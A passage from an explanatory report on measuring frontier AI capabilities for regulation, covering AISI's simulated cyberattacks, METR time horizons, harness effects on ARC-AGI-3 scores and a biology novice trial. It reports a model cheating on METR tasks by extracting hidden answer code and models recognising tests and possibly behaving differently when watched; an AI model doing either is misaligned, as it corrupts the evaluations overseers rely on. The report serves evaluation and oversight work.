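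A score is accurate only if the testers count every genuine success and nothing else. AISI records whether a model finishes the attack and how many of the 32 steps it completes, which separates a model that fails near the end from one that fails at the start. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Finally, the testers infer which side of the threshold the system is on, which requires a test that matches the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks refers to reasonably well-defended targets, but The Last Ones is barely defended. A model could finish it every time and still be below High. Consistent failure would be more informative, since a model that can't take over a weakly defended network is unlikely to take over a better-defended one.

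*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix faults that would cause spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Software and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is a long time if the developer updates the model every week.

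METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, shows how the final inference can work. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through a system copying itself and escaping control. It estimated that the new model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. This fitted the existing trend, and METR found no risky change in the model's design or training, so it called the model a low-risk improvement. Even the upper end of the range was less than a day's work, so the verdict depended much less on the exact estimate than on METR's earlier judgement about how much ability would be dangerous.

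### Ten attempts at one attack

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the success rate appears to have doubled.

A model behaves differently each time it attempts a task, so ten attempts give only a rough idea of its true success rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For 3 successes in 10, the standard exact method gives an interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about once in 40 sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the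 interval is about 26% to 88%.

Any true rate between 26% and 65% is consistent with both results. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. This is other evidence that it is better, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

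Testers also can't rule out a substantial success rate when a system fails every attempt in a small test. A system with a true success rate of 26% has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so after ten failures in ten attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. With a 26% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 59 consecutive failures to lower the upper limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so few testers will want to pay for 299 attempts.

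These intervals cover only chance variation between repeats of the same attack with the same settings. A different network might be much easier or harder. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated site with industrial equipment, and got stuck in the ordinary office computers. AISI therefore didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had never properly reached them.

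How many attempts a regulator needs depends on how the law words the threshold. If the threshold is being able to complete the attack at all, one genuine success is enough to show that a model meets it, and Mythos Preview had three. If the threshold is completing the attack at least half the time, neither 3 successes in 10 attempts nor 6 in 10 is enough to show whether a model meets it. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would show that it doesn't, because the 95% confidence interval would be about 21% to 40%.

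### How METR turns results into hours

A success rate on one simulated attack is hard to compare with success rates on other tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR researchers, proposed a common scale called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages their successful times, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no timings. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

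*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task, and *t* is the time a person needs for it. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses *h* and β to fit the model's actual successes and failures as closely as possible.

Claude Opus 4.6 has an *h* of about 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6, so the curve predicts that it will succeed on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes.

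A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's chance of completing a particular dangerous task from its horizon.

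Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. So extending an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The type of task matters even more. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research work. A legal threshold of "eight hours" would mean little unless the law specified the type of task.

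### Running out of hard tasks

Testers can find where a model starts to fail only if they have tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR enlarged its test suite in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there is very little data to show where its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

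The estimates also become sensitive to choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using only the tasks it had kept private, and the result fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from a few public research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. If a law had set its threshold at ten hours, including those tasks would have put the model above it.

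Another recalculation had an odder result, which a regulator would find hard to explain to a judge. METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

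The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

AISI has a similar problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

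Cheating made the problem worse when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a prohibited method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, and its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. The table compares the three results with those for earlier models, taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a compilation of METR's data.

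| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. For a threshold about hacking, though, some of the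 cheating would be relevant evidence, since finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is a form of hacking.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluator was depending partly on the developer's figures.

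Testers are trying to raise the upper limit of what their tests can measure. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for models to improve, but a person has to grade them, so two graders may disagree about whether a model has passed.

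METR has also tried a measure that gives partial credit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A measure like this can keep rising after a model is able to pass the task, though so far it covers only one kind of work.

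### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra has scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The puzzles are small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the standard harness.

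OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

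Many reports wrongly compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did too. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but comparing with 7.8% credits the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

Picking the best of several runs can also raise a score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, at different levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers attributed changes in OpenAI's figures to rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the highest score. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters here, but it could if the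 scores were close to a legal threshold.

### Which score should count?

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses, and a regulator needs both. A like-for-like score, measured with the same simple harness and budget for every model, is better for comparisons. Regulators can use it to check whether an update has made a system more capable, or whether a model matches the most advanced ones, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities requires.

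For a threshold based on danger, the regulator should judge a system by the most it can do, because an attacker will use the best tools available. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. This is sensible for customers and would give a regulator a reasonable minimum. But OpenAI looked for better settings because a low score was embarrassing, and a developer that feared an audit would have much less reason to look.

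Nobody knows when they have found "the most the system can do", so a law would have to say how hard testers must try. It could require a harness at least as good as the best one the developer sells or uses internally, and a budget that a serious attacker could afford. AISI already varies its budget by purpose. It allows 100 million tokens for its simulated attacks but 2.5 million for comparing models over time, a limit it admits understates their ability.

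The regulator must also choose a success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's best-known figures require only 50% success and so don't measure reliability. This is a good objection if someone wants to hand work to an AI system without checking it, but a weaker one for many attacks, because a criminal can keep trying. Reliability matters more for attacks in which a single failure would alert the defenders.

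Other critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that computers score all of them automatically, that none involves dealing with other agents and that few penalise mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. A regulator should take these objections seriously before using time horizons to predict job losses or automated research. They apply less to finding software flaws, because a computer can check the result in real life too.

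### Acting on an uncertain result

Tests detect large differences much more reliably than small ones. In METR's January data, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes (interval about 2 to 7), and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). None of the corrections METR has considered would come close to reversing that order. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Tests can therefore reliably show a regulator whether models have become far more capable in a year, but they usually can't show whether a model is 10% above a threshold.

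The law can allow for this by using the whole interval instead of the single best estimate. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is below it, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Because the upper end is above 16 hours, the developer would have to notify the regulator and pay for more tests. Restrictions on release would apply only if the lower end were also above 16 hours.

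Each of these triggers would affect how much testing a developer wants to do. More data usually narrows the interval, which lowers its upper end and raises its lower end. A developer would therefore have a reason to test thoroughly if it wanted to avoid the notice, but as little as possible if it wanted to avoid the restrictions. The regulator would have to set a minimum number of tasks and attempts, or run the tests itself.

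A case from November 2026 shows how soon such a rule might matter. METR spent more than two months examining internal data at Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If a regulator had set a threshold at double the earlier pace, the best estimate would be just below it, but much of the interval would be above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check her reading, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered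 most useful. Under a rule based on the interval, Anthropic would have to notify the regulator now, while the argument about restrictions continued.

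## Why can a test be wrong about what a system can do?

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects every attempt. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and its training data included the answers to 60 of the 200 problems in an exam. It gets those 60 right and half of the other 140, so it scores 65%. If testers run the exam a hundred times, their average will be very close to 65%, which is still 15 points above the model's true success rate.

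Other faults make scores too low. A system may do worse in a test than it could at its best, and evaluators call this difference the elicitation gap.

### Tests that stop too early

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on AISI's shorter cyber tasks increased the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

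More attempts under the lower limit would not have revealed most of this ability. The number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take on the task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed 10 million would have recorded a failure every time, and might have thought the result was reliable because it was consistent.

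A low token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizons is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million.

Testing with a high token limit can be fairly inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500. But each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Testers eventually have to stop, and if the score is still rising when they do, it is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

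Extra tokens help much less in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points or test points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
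| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models varied widely around the two largest averages, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The software tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already generous. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, was tiny, but raising it more than 600-fold changed almost nothing. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, hacking is one of the fields where a test with a low computation limit is most misleading.

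### Abilities added after the test

Even a generous test covers only the tools and methods available when it is run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training compute it would take to match later improvements to a model. If an improvement makes a model trained with compute *C* perform as well as an unimproved model trained with *C*′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*. After a small model, Toolformer, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, it beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

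Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. They put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. Some improvements cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000 on that scale, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

A gain of 5 would also undermine a compute threshold. On that task, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

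These estimates are rough and describe the models of 2023. Davidson and colleagues took results from other papers instead of running experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of following instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests.

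Simple additions still made a large difference in the 2026 experiments. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers, success rose by between 6 and 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was about 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Attackers often get such feedback without extra effort, but a patient asking for a diagnosis doesn't.

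### Failure on one task says little about another

People who can do a hard task can usually do the easier ones leading up to it, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions. This method works badly for AI, which can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. New versions also improve unevenly. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, though it has not yet published the full analysis.

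A regulator therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability just because a model failed at a task that seems simpler. A new model may also appear weaker than it is overall if the test includes several of the tasks on which it does worse than earlier models.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test record and one real record, the weakest models rated the test record as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

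Li and colleagues asked the models directly, with questions they chose to bring out the best performance. They treat the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, though they can't be sure the models answered honestly. Part of the apparent skill may also be a response to writing style, since all the models they compared rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most like real use.

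A model can come to recognise tests more often during training. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. This is good evidence that such a rise can happen, but it doesn't establish how common it is, or that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise at Anthropic, where the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such counts can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

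Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often said it was being tested.

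That evaluator was judging how the model tends to behave, not what it can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was artificial. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can perform below its ability on a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested therefore casts more doubt on reassuring capability results than on alarming ones.

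### Scores that are too high

Test questions get into training data easily, because developers collect text from the public internet and researchers publish their tests there. Researchers also reveal questions when they put them to a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that the studies had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models in roughly a year. If a developer trains on those conversations, a later model may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that questions from widely used tests have entered training data.

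Scoring rules can inflate results as well. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted an attempt as a success if any of the model's answers was right, even when nobody told the model which one was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting any right answer makes sense for judging what an attacker who can try every answer could do, but it overstates how well a model would do if it had to give a patient one answer. A faulty answer key can also lower scores. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly gets 90%.

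Even with perfect questions and fair scoring, a test can be easier than the real activity. For example, leading models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests leave out the practical work.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters known as classifiers switched off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The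 core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a substitute virus.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of their users succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of those with only the internet. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

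The trial is strong evidence that written tests overstated how much these models helped beginners, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't help. So few participants succeeded that the 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate on the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

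After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through almost every stage of the work, so a longer trial might have found a clearer benefit.

The models are now old, and the novices may not have got the most out of them. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, or of what models could do with better tools. The experiment shows that a written test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, but it may itself understate how much a model could help a determined, well-trained person.

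### Why "no evidence" is not "evidence of absence"

Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. They use a test with a 40% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it, and no chance of a false positive. If the model fails, there is still about a 20% chance that it has the ability. With a test that had a 95% chance of revealing it, the figure would have fallen to about 2%.

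If the weak test misses the ability through bad luck, independently each time, five failures in a row reduce the chance that the model has the ability to about 3%. But if the test misses it because the token limit is too low, failures after the first add no evidence, and the chance stays at about 20%. A report that the model failed every time could describe either case.

Published research often leaves readers unable to tell how strong a test was. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of papers that evaluated language models and compared the models they used with the best available at the time. On an index in which Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical paper's model was more than 10 points behind the best. That gap may be exaggerated, because most papers didn't give a test date and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that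 gave one, the gap was 3.5 points. About half the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An official who reads that AI can't do something may be reading about an old model without tools. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, so some of the negative conclusions may still be true.

Treating a weak test as proof of danger would be equally wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of testing create uncertainty and don't prove that a hidden dangerous ability exists. If a regulator took every failed test as a sign that the model was hiding an ability, no developer could ever show that its model was safe.

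### Ways to reduce the errors

The easiest improvement is to publish the conditions of each test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should present their results as lower bounds on what a model can do and disclose how they tried to bring out its best performance. A regulator could then distinguish a weak model from one that was given a small token budget. But a score is a lower bound only if the successes were genuine, and they may not be if the model saw the test material in training or the scoring was too generous.

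Developers can also promise to match their testing effort to the resources of the attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such commitment. The reviewers liked it but wanted to know what resources the developer had assumed. A testing budget that matches a lone criminal's resources would be far too small to match a state's.

Independent testers have less reason than developers to want a low score, and they can keep their questions secret. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with restricted access and new questions every month, run by organisations outside the AI companies. But outside testers usually know less about a model than its developer does, and may have less time to find the best way of using it. A model can also recognise an independent test, as the evaluator that declined to give a verdict found.

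Testers also need versions of a model without safeguards, whether or not the law entitles a regulator to them. If a model refuses to answer, the test doesn't measure its ability, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. The novice trial avoided this problem by switching off the safety classifiers. Testers would still have to examine the normal version to find out whether its safeguards work. They would also have to guard the unprotected version carefully, since it would be more useful to a thief than the product on sale.

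A safety margin allows for abilities that testers have missed or that someone may add later. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the level of ability considered dangerous. In AISI's tests, raising the token limit multiplied the leading models' cyber time horizon by seven, which suggests how large a margin might have to be. If a horizon of 14 hours were dangerous, a regulator relying on the test with the lower limit would have to act at 2 hours. That would cover many models that could never reach 14 hours, so testing with the higher limit may be better than widening the margin. No single margin will suit every field, since extra tokens made almost no difference to medical advice.

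Repeating tests after release catches improvements that nobody foresaw. It also accounts for falling prices, because what only a government can afford one year may be within a criminal's budget a few years later. If the new results show a danger, the developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. The most demanding tests of open models therefore have to come before release.

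Real use can reveal problems that no test included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information, a problem that may become apparent only in practice. Developers can look for such problems in the records of models that run on their own servers, but not in those of copies that run elsewhere. These records mostly show what ordinary customers achieve. In the novice trial, people who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so even a large volume of use may reveal little about what an expert could do with the same model.

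## Do capabilities arrive suddenly, and can a crossing be forecast?

Tests measure systems that already exist. To prepare in time, a regulator also needs to know whether dangerous abilities build up visibly over several models or can be missing from one model and present in the next.

### The reports of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no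 better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Experts can misread a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute. If an official had asked GPT-3's developers in 2020 whether such models could ever do the task, they might have given a discouraging answer.

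### The reply of 2023

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that researchers' scoring methods had created the jumps. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of addition. All-or-nothing scoring treats an answer with one wrong digit the same as one that is off by a billion digits, so it hides the gradual progress of small models. Schaeffer also produced a jump by applying similarly harsh scoring to an image model, although nobody had claimed emergent abilities in that field.

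For example, a model might attempt a task with ten steps. If it has the same chance of success at every step and its errors are independent, as in the earlier 20-step example, its chance of getting all ten steps right is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success on the whole ten-step task | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | About 3 steps |
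| 0.90 | 35% | About 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | About 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | About 69 steps |

A tester who gives credit for each correct step sees a rise from 80% to 99%, while one who counts only finished tasks sees the same improvement as a rise from 11% to 90%. The second tester would barely detect earlier progress, because an improvement from 50% to 60% per step raises whole-task success only from 0.1% to 0.6%. With 20 attempts, that tester would probably record no successes at either level.

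The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If *p* is the success rate per step, the model completes a task of ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it increases the length of task the model can complete half the time from about 69 steps to about 690.

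Wei and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't involve a chain of steps. The gradual rise in probability also didn't show at what size a model would start to succeed.

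That last point counts against Stanford HAI's more optimistic conclusion in 2023 that AGI "will be foreseeable". A curve that looks smooth afterwards helps a regulator only if someone was measuring the right quantity beforehand and knew what level of it the task required.

### Why a regulator may still face a jump

Harm can depend on completing the whole task. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station hasn't shut it down. For the station's operator, the rise in the attacker's success rate from 11% to 90% is therefore real, even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

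The jump is smaller if a person helps. Suppose a criminal can repair one failed step in each attempt. At 80% per step, the attack succeeds 38% of the time instead of 11%, and at 90%, 74% instead of 35%. Whole-task scores for a model working alone would then rise too late to serve as a warning. Scores for separate steps are a more useful early signal, which is a good reason for AISI to record how many of the 32 steps of its simulated attack each model completes.

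Real models also break the assumption of a constant success rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and told them which words to look up, so they only had to keep a running total. Most got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in the main comparison fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own.

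Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, could not complete four steps in one turn without intermediate reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Developers made that gain by changing the method, and a curve fitted to earlier models would probably not have predicted it.

### What later research adds

Work since 2025 has not fully supported either side. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Small changes in the experiment also affected the results. Performance on one test of common-sense questions improved steadily in one research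 group's set-up and erratically in another's. Lourie and colleagues describe current practice and think better methods might make prediction more reliable.

Better scoring does not remove every jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp improvements persisted under continuous measures. Chance in training may explain some jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small models on addition, changing only the random starting conditions. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one good at longer sums and one poor at them. A developer that trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump just because its small model landed in the poor group and its larger one in the good group.

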